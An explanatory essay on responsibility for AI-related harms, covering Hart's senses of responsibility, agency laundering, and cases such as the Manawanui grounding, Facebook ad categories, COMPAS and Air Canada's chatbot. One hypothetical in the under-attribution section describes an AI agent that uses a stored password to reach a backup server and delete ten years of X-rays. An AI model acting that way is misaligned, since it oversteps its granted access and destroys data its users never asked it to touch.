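# Blaming the AI: agency laundering, the "mere tool" excuse, and which misattribution is more dangerous

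## What does it mean to say that an AI system did something?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen job applicants, steer vehicles, advise doctors and carry out tasks online, and sometimes people are harmed as a result. Anyone describing such a harm has to say who or what did it, for example whether the system or the employer rejected the applicant. A description can wrongly attribute to the system a choice that a person or organisation made. Philosophers speak of *agency laundering* when people put a technology between themselves and an outcome so that others cannot get a proper account of it. A description can also treat the system as a passive instrument and leave out what it contributed. Both mistakes are easy to make because "did it", "caused it" and "was responsible for it" sound like the same claim. A story about a shipwreck is usually used to distinguish them.

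### The drunken captain

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost his ship and everyone on it but himself. Hart used the word "responsible" in nearly every sentence, with changing meanings. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, and he was responsible for the wreck. Some people thought him insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The courts found him responsible too, although he always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints the passage and sets out the four senses that Hart drew from it.

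*Role responsibility* is a duty to look after something because of one's position. The captain had it from the day he took command, before anything went wrong. Hart interpreted "position" broadly. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role responsibility. Karin Boxer, who discusses this example in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, thinks the category should also include the duty every normal adult has to keep her own conduct within moral bounds.

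*Causal responsibility* means being a key part of the explanation of why something happened. A storm or a rusty bolt can have it, and it does not by itself imply blame. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and crashes. Her failure to stop caused the crash, but she may still be blameless.

The doctors vouched for the captain's *capacity responsibility*, the mental abilities a person needs before anyone can fairly hold her to account. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds that Hart's argument centres on a person's ability to understand the considerations that bear on her action and to direct her own behaviour. The remaining sense, *liability*, concerns who must pay compensation or be punished. Liability usually follows fault, but the law can impose it without fault. Under strict liability, a company may owe money for a defective product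 even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) count a person as morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty that bears on it, her action is a key part of the explanation, and she had the necessary capacities, which they take to include access to the relevant facts. She then owes other people an answer. Here they follow the philosopher Angela Smith, who describes a morally responsible person as "open, in principle, to demands for justification regarding that thing".

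*Answerability* means being someone from whom others may rightly demand reasons for what happened. It differs from guilt, since a person with good reasons can meet the demand by giving them. A causal explanation of the event isn't enough. For example, "The ship was heading north and there was a reef to the north" explains a wreck, but not why the captain was below deck drinking.

### An autopilot on the bridge

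Suppose Hart's captain had been using an AI autopilot. After the wreck, he tells the court that the autopilot steered the ship onto the rocks, so he is not to blame. He may well be right about what the autopilot did.

Something similar happened with a non-AI autopilot. On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board, and it sank the next day. The crew had not realised that the autopilot was still on, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's statement *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). In passages of the final report quoted by the NZ Herald, the court of inquiry found that staying in autopilot kept the ship on a course of 340 degrees, toward land, until it grounded. This is compatible with the court's finding that the direct cause was a series of human errors: the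 crew put the ship on a heading toward land and did not disengage the autopilot.

They are compatible because an outcome can have more than one cause. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* with a test from legal theory. A condition counts as *a* cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. For the imaginary wreck, the set might be that someone entered a heading toward the rocks, the autopilot held that heading, and nobody was on watch to correct it. If any one of these is removed, the other two no longer guarantee a wreck. The autopilot therefore counts as a cause, and so does the captain who left the bridge unattended. The test does not settle which of them was *the* cause, and that question is often unhelpful.

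The captain also keeps his duty. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have a task, such as avoiding obstacles, but hold that it cannot have moral or legal duties. The captain handed over the steering in his role as captain, and only he can explain why he left the autopilot on so close to a coast and what he knew about its faults. The autopilot has no reasons of its own to give in his place. Rubel and colleagues remark that people may be impressed or baffled if an autopilot brings a ship safely through, but that respect and admiration for the algorithm would be out of place. Resentment toward it after a wreck would be equally misplaced.

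None of this proves that the captain is to blame. If the manufacturer concealed a defect that no sailor could have detected, he has a good answer, and the manufacturer is the next to be asked for reasons. But he has to give that answer, and just blaming the machine is not enough. In Hart's original story, he blamed the weather in the same way.

Regulators of real ships have taken a similar line. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from an office on land. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory, and it leaves open who is liable after an accident. The legal scholar da Luz warns in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State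 Duties and the Architecture of Control* that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. A master ashore who lacks the information, time or means to intervene cannot carry out that duty. So the captain's excuse generally fails, but in a particular case it may contain a serious complaint about how somebody else arranged his job.

### Who else is on board

The *Manawanui*'s autopilot held a heading that a person had chosen. Many AI systems are less predictable than that, because their makers train them on data rather than writing instructions for every situation. Porter and colleagues work through an invented case in which a crewless cargo ship loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt has crusted over its camera lenses, and the collision-avoidance system, which learned to recognise obstacles from examples, fails to classify the vessel ahead in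 time. Several of the other vessel's crew die.

Nobody told the system to ignore a ship, so it is natural to call the failure the system's own. Porter and colleagues partly agree. They count the failure as a cause but call it an "omission\*", with an asterisk to distinguish a machine's output from a human omission. They also examine the roles of the people and companies involved. The operator on shore could not steer without a connection, but perhaps could have raised an alarm. The owner could probably have foreseen that badly maintained cameras would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer had judged the system safe to install, and another company had supplied it.

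It helps to name these three positions for AI in general. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* puts it to work and gives it access to whatever it operates on, and the *user* makes the particular request. In the collision, the supplier is a developer, the shipowner is a deployer, and the operator on shore is closest to a user. One company can hold more than one position.

The distance between them grows with *AI agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human approval along the way. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on civil liability, contrasts two requests. If a user asks a chatbot to draft an email, the user reads the text and decides whether to send it. If the user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may compare prices across several airlines, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no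 further human input. If it books a flight to the wrong city, there are several possible answers to "who did that?", and the user and the developer may both be unable to reconstruct the steps that led to the mistake.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose systems and to governance bodies such as regulators, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. The question about responsibility concerned who can and should act to reduce risks, and who allows the harm by failing to act. The answers are therefore mostly evidence about role responsibility, and a deployer could not cite them after an accident to show that the developer was to blame.

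The *artifact view* is a simpler way to assign everything to people. On this view, whatever an AI system does is ultimately the doing of the people who made it. Porter and colleagues come close to this when they argue that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to individuals and institutions, since an AI system cannot choose to act differently. But they include owners and operators as well as makers, and some philosophers doubt that responsibility can always be traced to a person, which is the problem of *responsibility gaps*.

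### Two ways to get it wrong

*Over-attribution* is crediting an AI system with a larger part in an action, or more responsibility for it, than it has, which hides the part people played. Suppose a letting agency uses a program to score prospective tenants. The manager sets it to reject anyone who has changed jobs in the past year, and the staff tell a rejected nurse that the AI decided against her. That is over-attribution about causes, because the program only applied the manager's rule. Now suppose the manager wrote no such rule and the program derived the pattern from old tenancy records. "The AI scored you down for changing jobs" is then accurate. But if the agency adds that it therefore has nothing to explain, it over-attributes responsibility, because it bought the program, let the scores decide applications and never checked them.

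*Under-attribution* means treating an AI system as a passive instrument and so missing its own contribution to a harm. Suppose a clerk at a dental practice asks an AI agent to free up some space on the office computer. The agent finds a stored password, logs into the backup server and deletes ten years of X-rays. The practice's owner says that software is only a tool and that the clerk deleted the files. As a causal explanation, this omits the most important part, which is that the agent took steps the clerk never requested and had no reason to expect.

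Under-attribution of responsibility is harder to define. If AI systems cannot be morally responsible, as most philosophers and lawyers currently hold, then the agent has no moral responsibility to overlook. But it did have a task, which it performed badly, and an owner who ignores this will judge the clerk as though she had ordered each step herself. If an AI system could one day have the capacities that answerability requires, people could also make the error more literally, by refusing to treat such a system as answerable when it is.

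A person can avoid both errors at once. Admitting that the agent went looking for a password does not excuse anybody. It raises questions for the developer, about why the agent behaves like that, and for the owner, about why it could reach the backups at all.

### What hangs on the wording

NHS England, which runs the English health service, has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues, who report this advice, think the worry is overstated. Causing a harm is necessary for being liable or blameworthy but not sufficient, and an investigator who keeps this in mind can look into any cause without implying that someone is to blame.

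The subject of the sentence tends to determine whom people question first. "The clerk deleted the X-rays" leads to a disciplinary meeting with the clerk, while "the agent deleted the X-rays" leads to a complaint to the software company. Neither wording leads people straight to the owner who connected the agent to the backups.

The wrong party may also end up paying compensation because its role is the easiest to describe. In the collision that Porter and colleagues imagine, tracing the system's failure to a person or company could be so complicated that the claimants are tempted to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, simply because that case is easier to prove.

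What people repair also depends on which account they accept. If the inquiry into the *Manawanui* had stopped at "the autopilot steered onto the reef", engineers would have examined an autopilot that was holding its course, while stopping at "the crew left the autopilot on" might have led to a reminder to check the switch. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) reports that the court found twelve further contributing factors, including gaps in training, weak supervision, missing procedures and haste, and nine recommendations followed. Rear Admiral Garin Golding, the head of the navy, added that the fleet's ships have so little in common that sailors must learn new procedures each time they move from one to another, a problem that no study of that one night on the bridge would have revealed.

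## What is agency laundering?

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term *agency laundering* for arranging matters beforehand so that nobody thinks to ask who is responsible. By contrast, a captain who blames his autopilot after a wreck makes his excuse openly, and a court can examine and reject it. *Agency Laundering and Algorithmic Decision Systems* (Rubel, Pham and Castro 2019) first described the idea in terms of the power a person has in practice and the power she has on paper. Their longer article of the same year rebuilt it on Hart's senses of responsibility, and a chapter of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) repeated that version with a few additions.

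### The chair and her committee

Their main example doesn't involve a computer. The chair of a department at the invented Cheese State University has authority over its curriculum and wants to drop phlogiston studies, named after a substance that chemists once wrongly believed escaped from burning things. She could cancel the courses herself, but the colleagues who teach them would be furious. So she hands curriculum decisions to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogiston specialists complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

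According to Rubel and colleagues, a person launders her agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She sees to it that something else (a process, a person or a machine) becomes part of the explanation of what happens in that area.
3. She suggests, openly or by implication, that this other thing has qualities that matter morally, such as being neutral, relevant or reliable.
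4. The second and third steps together hide how much she had to do with the outcome.
5. As a result, she fails to give a proper account of something for which she is responsible.

The chair meets every condition. The curriculum is her job. The committee does vote, so it is a real cause of the change. By appointing it, she implies that its members will weigh the evidence and might surprise her, which she knows is untrue. Colleagues who want to know who ended phlogiston studies therefore learn only that a committee did. They can ask her why she delegated the decision, but they don't know to ask why she wanted the subject gone. Her reply to the complaints is accurate, since the committee did decide, and this makes her harder to catch than someone who tells a plain lie.

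In a case that Rubel and colleagues call "Democratic Chair", a second chair also thinks the subject should be dropped, and she knows it has so little support that any full committee will vote it out. She delegates because she believes a department should make such decisions together. The first three conditions hold for her too, and plausibly the fourth, since the committee may obscure her part in putting the subject up for review. But the fifth does not, because she only has to explain why she formed the committee, and her colleagues will expect her to do so.

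Both chairs wanted and foresaw the same result, but the democratic chair's colleagues can learn her real reasons simply by asking. An organisation therefore does not launder its agency merely by giving a decision to an AI system whose results it can predict. In their 2021 chapter, Rubel and colleagues imagine a criminal justice agency that knows its staff judge defendants arbitrarily. It replaces their judgement with a risk-scoring program and admits that the program has biases of its own. The agency has to defend its choice of the program, but it has not hidden that choice.

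Real managers will often resemble both chairs. A chair can sincerely believe in committees and also be relieved to have one to hide behind. The five conditions are little help in deciding how strong the second motive must be before delegation becomes laundering.

### What the chair did wrong

The name comes from money laundering. A criminal with a suspicious amount of cash can add it to the takings of a legal, cash-heavy business so it all looks like ordinary income. Similarly, the chair mixes her own action with those of a respectable committee. Rubel and colleagues add that they are not arguing by analogy, because decisions are not like cash.

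The comparison fails in one important way, because laundered money was dirty to begin with, while the chair's decision may have been a good one. She had the authority to make it, and the university may lose little without phlogiston studies. Rubel and colleagues still find two wrongs in what she did. She deceived her colleagues about how the department reached its decision, and she prevented them from demanding her reasons. The second wrong is more serious because Rubel and colleagues equate responsibility with being open to such demands, so someone who blocks them makes it impossible for others to hold her responsible at all.

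Even if the decision was right, the colleagues have lost the chance to check it. If the chair dropped the subject because of a mistaken enrolment figure, nobody will correct her, because nobody knows she relied on it.

Laundering is wrong because it blocks the demand, so a bare excuse does not qualify. In a footnote to the 2021 chapter, Rubel and colleagues describe simply blaming the computer as a straightforward denial of responsibility, and they regard laundering as more insidious. Hart's captain, who blames the winter storms, is therefore not laundering his agency. The letting agency that told a nurse the AI had decided against her probably is, because she doesn't know that there is a manager's rule to object to.

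### Facebook and Uber

In September 2017, ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's self-service advertising system let them target a category of users called "Jew hater". The category's 2,274 people were too few for an ad purchase, so the system suggested adding "Second Amendment", a reference to the US constitutional right to bear arms, to raise the audience to 119,000. The reporters instead chose several Nazi-themed categories and the followers of a German far-right party, and paid $30 to promote three posts. Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes. According to ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters*, an algorithm had probably created the categories from what users had listed in their profiles as an interest, employer or field of study.

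Facebook removed the categories and promised improvements. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, wrote that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept this but still consider it a clear case of agency laundering. Facebook runs the platform and already restricts some advertising, so it is responsible for what advertisers can do there. It let an algorithm create and suggest the categories, and by selling them with no human check, it implied that they were useful and acceptable. This drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decisions to build such a system, spend little on monitoring it and profit from it. Sandberg's statement gave no reasons for those decisions.

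Rubel and colleagues agree that the users who wrote the entries, and any advertiser who exploited them, acted wrongly, but they deny that this determines Facebook's responsibility. Whether Facebook knew of the problem or was merely careless affects how much responsibility it had, but in their view the company "laundered whatever degree of agency it had" either way.

The case is somewhat less clear than they suggest. A company that had honestly overlooked something would have said much the same as Sandberg, and one of Facebook's product managers told ProPublica that "we know we have more work to do", which at least accepts that the work was Facebook's. But Facebook had been warned a year earlier, when ProPublica bought a housing advertisement that excluded African-American, Hispanic and Asian-American users. After that, Facebook had good reason to inspect the categories its algorithm was producing.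 Its replies in 2017 did not explain why it hadn't, and that omission is the strongest support for the charge of laundering.

Uber's driver app provides two cases that look alike. In the first, the app keeps a driver on the road. It may notify her near the end of her shift that she has almost reached her goal of earning $50, or offer her the next passenger before she has dropped off the current one. In the second, the app predicts when *surge pricing* will apply, meaning the higher fares Uber charges when passengers greatly outnumber drivers, and prompts her to work at those times.

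Rubel and colleagues do not count the goal reminders as laundering, though they may be manipulative, as critics have said, because Uber's role is obvious. A spokesperson described the tactics to the New York Times as ways to encourage driving. They would make an exception if the app had something like an addictive hold on drivers, because Uber's influence would then be much greater than it appeared, and a proper account would have to include that.

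Suppose Uber's app tells a driver that surge pricing is likely in Times Square on New Year's Eve. She goes there, but so do many other drivers who received the same message. With so many cars there, the surge disappears, and she carries her passenger at the normal fare. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Yet Uber had decided what counts as a surge, built the system that calculates it, and sent the messages that helped end it. Rubel and colleagues therefore find that Uber's prompts meet all five conditions.

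The excuse here is the market rather than the algorithm. The algorithm makes a surge look like something Uber merely forecasts, when Uber is partly producing it. On this analysis, Uber could stop laundering without paying anyone more, just by telling drivers that its prompts make a surge less likely. Drivers might still resent the arrangement, but they would know that Uber was responsible for it.

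### Houston's teachers and a Wisconsin sentence

In 2012 the Houston school district set out to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. To identify them it used EVAAS, a proprietary program from the company SAS that uses annual standardised tests to estimate how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress. Over the first three years the district "exited" between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on due process because they had no way to check their scores. The district had told them that correcting one teacher's score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too.

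The district defended EVAAS by saying that it reliably measures pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that measuring a pupil's progress is different from measuring a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores, and that rankings of teachers are unstable "even under the best conditions". Given these flaws, the district was probably wrong about many of the teachers it said had lost their jobs for being ineffective. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its responsibility for the dismissals. They think this matters more in a public body than in a private firm, because the public has a stake in how a school system treats its staff.

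The fourth condition fits this case poorly. People in Houston knew that the district had chosen EVAAS and was dismissing teachers because of it. The district lacked a good reason, but giving a bad reason is different from hiding one's part in a decision. In the 2021 chapter, Rubel and colleagues add that the evaluation "positively misdirects" anyone who looks for reasons. They are partly right, because a dismissed teacher will try to dispute her effectiveness with a formula that she cannot inspect, when her real dispute is with the officials who treated the formula as proof. But if every poorly justified use of a score counted as laundering, the term would be too broad to be useful.

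They use their last case to show that the definition has limits. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge had a report that included results from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from criminal records, questionnaires and details such as work, housing and friends. The judge referred to COMPAS's classification of Loomis as high risk and gave him a sentence in the maximum range, although Northpointe, the developer, had made clear that the program was not designed for sentencing. The judge also cited Loomis's conduct, including his behaviour under earlier supervision.

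In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how trial courts may use COMPAS scores in future. Courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must support any use of a score with independent factors, and every report that contains a score must include warnings about its limitations. Rubel and colleagues argue that these requirements prevent laundering, because a judge who must give his own reasons cannot use the COMPAS score in place of an explanation. If a judge thought hard about a sentence but wrote only that he agreed with the COMPAS score, he would be laundering his agency even if the sentence was correct.

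The rules are less certain to work in a courtroom. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the instructions. A judge may let the score sway him and then write down respectable reasons for the sentence he has already chosen. Rubel and colleagues observe that those reasons would then hide the part COMPAS played. This would be under-attribution, because the judge would be fully answerable on paper and nobody would examine the program that had influenced him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in *Loomis*, would have required sentencing courts to put more on record about the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence, which would make such influence easier to spot.

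### Bias laundering and masking

The idea of laundering through machine learning is older than the five conditions. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Berkeley in June 2016 that machine learning is "an ingenious way of disclaiming responsibility for anything" and "like money laundering for bias". In the talk, published on Idle Words as *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), he argues that people might accuse programmers of manipulating an ordinary algorithm, whereas a system that learns from data makes existing conditions look mathematically inevitable. In a later remark, which Willison (2019) recorded, he describes lenders who dislike the limits on discrimination and deliberately use machine learning so that they can blame the mathematics.

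Rubel and colleagues illustrate *bias laundering* with predictive policing. If police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily, their records will show more crime there, and even a program that processes those records without mathematical error will send more patrols to the same streets. The result looks neutral to anyone who does not ask where the records came from. They treat this as one kind of agency laundering. Agency laundering can also hide many other wrongs and, as the chair's committee shows, can occur where there is no underlying wrong. Bias can also exist without laundering. A police force that explained how its records came about, and why it used them regardless, would be taking responsibility for its decision, even if the decision was bad.

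*Masking* requires a person who intends to discriminate and uses data mining as the instrument. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, use the word for data mining that produces discriminatory results while concealing the intention behind them. An employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women might choose a model because it can detect them from their shopping habits. Barocas observes in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* that conscious prejudice enters such a scheme twice, when someone decides to infer which group a person belongs to and when they decide to disadvantage her for it. Masking can be part of agency laundering, but a person can mask without holding any particular position of responsibility or recommending the tool to anyone.

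Barocas and Selbst think that discrimination by algorithm is "almost always" unintentional, which makes it hard to trace and to explain to a court. An employer can still engage in agency laundering after discovering unintended discrimination. For example, if a company's hiring program turns out to reject older applicants and the company responds that the program is objective, it is using the program to avoid accounting for discrimination it didn't intend.

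### Does laundering have to be deliberate?

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering requires intent, although the first chair is scheming and the word "laundering" suggests a crime. They think inadvertent laundering is compatible with their definition, but that its moral importance needs more study.

None of the five conditions mentions a purpose. But when Rubel and colleagues explain why the democratic chair is innocent, they say that her committee is not a sham set up to let her avoid giving an account, which sounds like a point about purpose. The two can be reconciled because her motive determines what a truthful account would contain. She delegated for the sake of shared government, so she owes her colleagues that explanation, and she gives it. The first chair delegated to secure a result but gives her colleagues a different explanation. On this reading, someone who gives the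 wrong account by mistake also meets the fifth condition. The Facebook case depends on this reading, since Rubel and colleagues never argue that Facebook automated its advertising to escape blame.

*The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, describes how agency laundering can happen by accident. An organisation uses a system that is hard to understand, and its staff explain it in human terms to help the people affected. A bank clerk might tell a customer that the algorithm looked at her history and decided she was too great a risk. The customer then believes she knows who turned her down and does not think to challenge the threshold the bank chose. Johnston argues that explanations can help close responsibility gaps, but only if they avoid this kind of laundering.

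The clerk is much less blameworthy than the first chair, although the customer is in the same position as the chair's colleagues. Asking a second time can help distinguish a well-meaning clerk from a launderer. The clerk can forward the question of who set the threshold, while a launderer will refer the customer back to the algorithm.

### "It malfunctioned"

In all of Rubel and colleagues' cases, the organisation praises its system or implies something good about it by relying on it. An organisation can also do the opposite and announce that its system malfunctioned. It is unclear whether the third condition covers this. A malfunction is morally relevant in the ordinary sense, because it may excuse the owner. But the qualities they list are all good ones, and a broken machine offers little of the respectability that a money launderer needs from a front business.

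A company that gives a system important work implies that the system can do it, and tends to call the system faulty only after someone is harmed. Rubel and colleagues discuss a case like this when they consider the claim that nobody is responsible for what some learning machines do. A manufacturer sells a learning toy as safe for children, and after the toy injures a child, the manufacturer says that nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn. They count that excuse as agency laundering.

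Read strictly, their fourth condition does not quite cover this case, because it requires the praise in the third condition to hide who is responsible, and here the later plea hides it. A small amendment would solve this by letting the third condition include any quality that makes the system seem like the right place to look for an explanation. Neutrality has that effect when a system seems to be working, and a malfunction or a "mind of its own" has it when a system has just caused harm.

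The amendment should not make every report of a malfunction count as laundering. A company that reports a fault may be giving useful information, and if it also explains how it tested the system and why it trusted the system with the task, it has given an account. If it reports only the malfunction, it may just be making the bare excuse that Rubel and colleagues distinguish from laundering. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls this excuse using the computer as a scapegoat, and objects that blaming a computer system credits it with intentions it does not have. That objection works against scapegoating because the excuse is visible, but with laundering, somebody first has to discover that there was a human decision to ask about.

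### Only a metaphor?

In 2019, Rubel and colleagues answered this charge by denying that they were being metaphorical, or at least any more so than people who talk about money laundering, since nobody literally washes banknotes. They called agency laundering "a concept and a name". In their 2021 chapter, they conceded that the phrase is a metaphor but defended it as useful because it gives people the gist before they have followed the whole argument. They also qualified their claim that agency is what gets laundered, adding the word "typically". A reviewer had asked whether somebody might keep her agency and launder only her accountability. Rubel and colleagues answered that accountability is what she avoids, and that she avoids it by disguising her agency, just as a criminal avoids the police by disguising his money.

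Whatever one calls it, the concept is useful if it separates cases that would otherwise look the same, and the two chairs and the two kinds of Uber prompt suggest that it can. It also identifies a problem other than bias and harm, the subjects of most criticism of algorithms. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* lists laundering as one of four ways algorithmic decisions can conflict with agency and respect for people. It is the only one of the four that concerns the people who use the system rather than the treatment of people subject to its decisions.

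### How far the idea stretches

Agency can be laundered through almost anything, not only a committee. A carmaker could put a human driver in an autonomous vehicle, leave her too little time to react, and let the public suppose that she was in control. Rubel and colleagues say that this could be laundering too, with a person in the algorithm's usual role. Some of their listeners asked about the 2016 Brexit referendum, which David Cameron called as prime minister. He later defended it on the grounds that it had been in his party's manifesto and that parliament had legislated for it. In their 2019 article, Rubel and colleagues leave readers to judge whether that account was adequate, and they dropped the example from the book.

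Later writers have found something similar in the vocabulary people use for AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* criticizes the phrase "accountable algorithms", which is popular among people who want more accountability, because algorithms cannot be accountable and the phrase draws attention away from the systems and institutions in which they operate. Researchers who study the fairness of a program used in bail decisions, for example, can miss inequities in the courts around it. Hipólito (2026), in a July talk at a philosophy conference, similarly objected to the label "Agentic AI", which in her view obscures institutional incentives and human choices. These critics describe a habit of speech with no particular launderer behind it. The five conditions apply only when a company with something to explain takes advantage of that habit.

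*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defines an *ethics sink* as a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, that people fail to notice because they have credited the wrong entity with moral agency. Agency laundering differs in that it hides someone who is responsible. The paper's remedy for ethics sinks starts with design. Giving a benefits office a chatbot that talks like a caseworker makes claimants more likely to mistake the chatbot's explanations for the office's own, and the paper treats such design decisions as moral acts in themselves. The office as a whole still owes the claimant an explanation, because its decisions would not be legitimate without one.

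A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) is worried about *responsibility laundering*, chiefly from proposals to grant AI systems even limited legal personhood. The excuse in the article is "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." On its own, this is only a bare denial, which Rubel and colleagues exclude from agency laundering. Personhood could turn it into laundering, because the law itself would treat the system as a proper party to hold to account. An injured person might then have to sue an AI agent with no assets, while the company that deployed it stayed out of the case. The nearest financial equivalent is the shell company, which criminals use to conceal who owns something.

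## How do organisations shift blame onto AI systems in practice?

When something goes wrong and an organisation blames its AI system, it usually says that the system made the decision, that it malfunctioned, or that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Any of these claims can be true, and each needs a different check. If the system made the decision, somebody gave it that decision to make. If it malfunctioned, it did something other than what people built it or told it to do. The result was unforeseeable only if nobody had the relevant facts or could easily have found them.

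### "The system decided"

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada employees later said the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

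Air Canada was fairly candid at first. Business Law Today reports that a representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out that it had also linked to the page on bereavement travel, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But Air Canada still refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, it argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

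In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect describing its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or the chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq.

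The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's summary of what Air Canada's argument implied, as the passage of the decision quoted in Sookman (2024) shows. Many accounts of the case, including the one in Business Law Today, attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline itself. Air Canada's actual argument also covered its human staff, so it did not depend on the chatbot having any special independence. The tribunal remarked that the airline never explained the basis for its argument.

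Air Canada meets most of the five conditions of agency laundering. It was responsible for what it told customers, put a chatbot between itself and them, implied by doing so that the chatbot's answers were reliable, and failed to give a proper account. But it did not hide its part, since Moffatt knew whose chatbot it was and brought the claim against the airline. Its argument was therefore a bare denial, which Rubel and colleagues distinguish from laundering. The airline apparently gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it, so the tribunal could decide who should pay without anyone learning why the website contained two conflicting answers.

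Employers who attribute layoffs to AI similarly claim that the technology has decided how many people they need. US companies announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them (4.5 per cent), according to figures from the research firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in Fortune (2026). They blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000. HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that one economist thought the AI figure implausible because the technology was too new to have had such an effect.

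Some companies are suspected of blaming AI for layoffs they made for other reasons, a practice the market research firm Forrester has called "AI-washing". Small (2026), in *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs*, lists reasons that companies may prefer not to give, such as overhiring during the pandemic or missing financial targets. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. The firm suspected some of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". The next month, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told Fortune (2026) that she saw no major effect of AI on the economy as a whole.

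These national figures cannot show that a particular company gave a false reason for its layoffs. Even if all 55,000 employees had lost their jobs to AI, the effect would be hard to find in statistics for the whole US labour market. The figures are, however, good evidence against the claim that AI was causing mass unemployment in early 2026. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) takes a middle position, that the disruption is real in some parts of the labour market but people commonly overstate its scale.

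The companies' statements also varied. Pinterest announced that it would cut 15 per cent of its workforce to move resources into AI-focused roles. This describes how its managers want to spend money, and employees can dispute it on those terms. It does not imply that software had taken over the departing employees' work.

Such an announcement could be laundering only if the AI is a real part of the explanation, as the department chair's committee was. A company that hired too many people in 2021 and blames software that does none of their work is giving a false reason, not laundering. If a company cut jobs because tests showed that its software could do half the work, its explanation is true. Laundering is most likely when a company cuts jobs in the hope that AI will eventually do the work, then says the technology made the cuts unavoidable. Its employees will argue about what AI can do instead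 of asking who chose to make the cuts before anyone knew. Forrester's term "AI-washing" covers both false reasons and premature cuts of this kind, so the accusation alone doesn't establish which of the two a company is guilty of.

### "The system malfunctioned"

England cancelled its summer 2020 school exams because of the pandemic. In a letter of 31 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades was similar to that of earlier years. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's statistical model then used each school's past results, adjusted for the earlier attainment of its current pupils, to calculate how many of each grade the school should receive, and assigned them in order of rank. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, the model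 lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' estimates.

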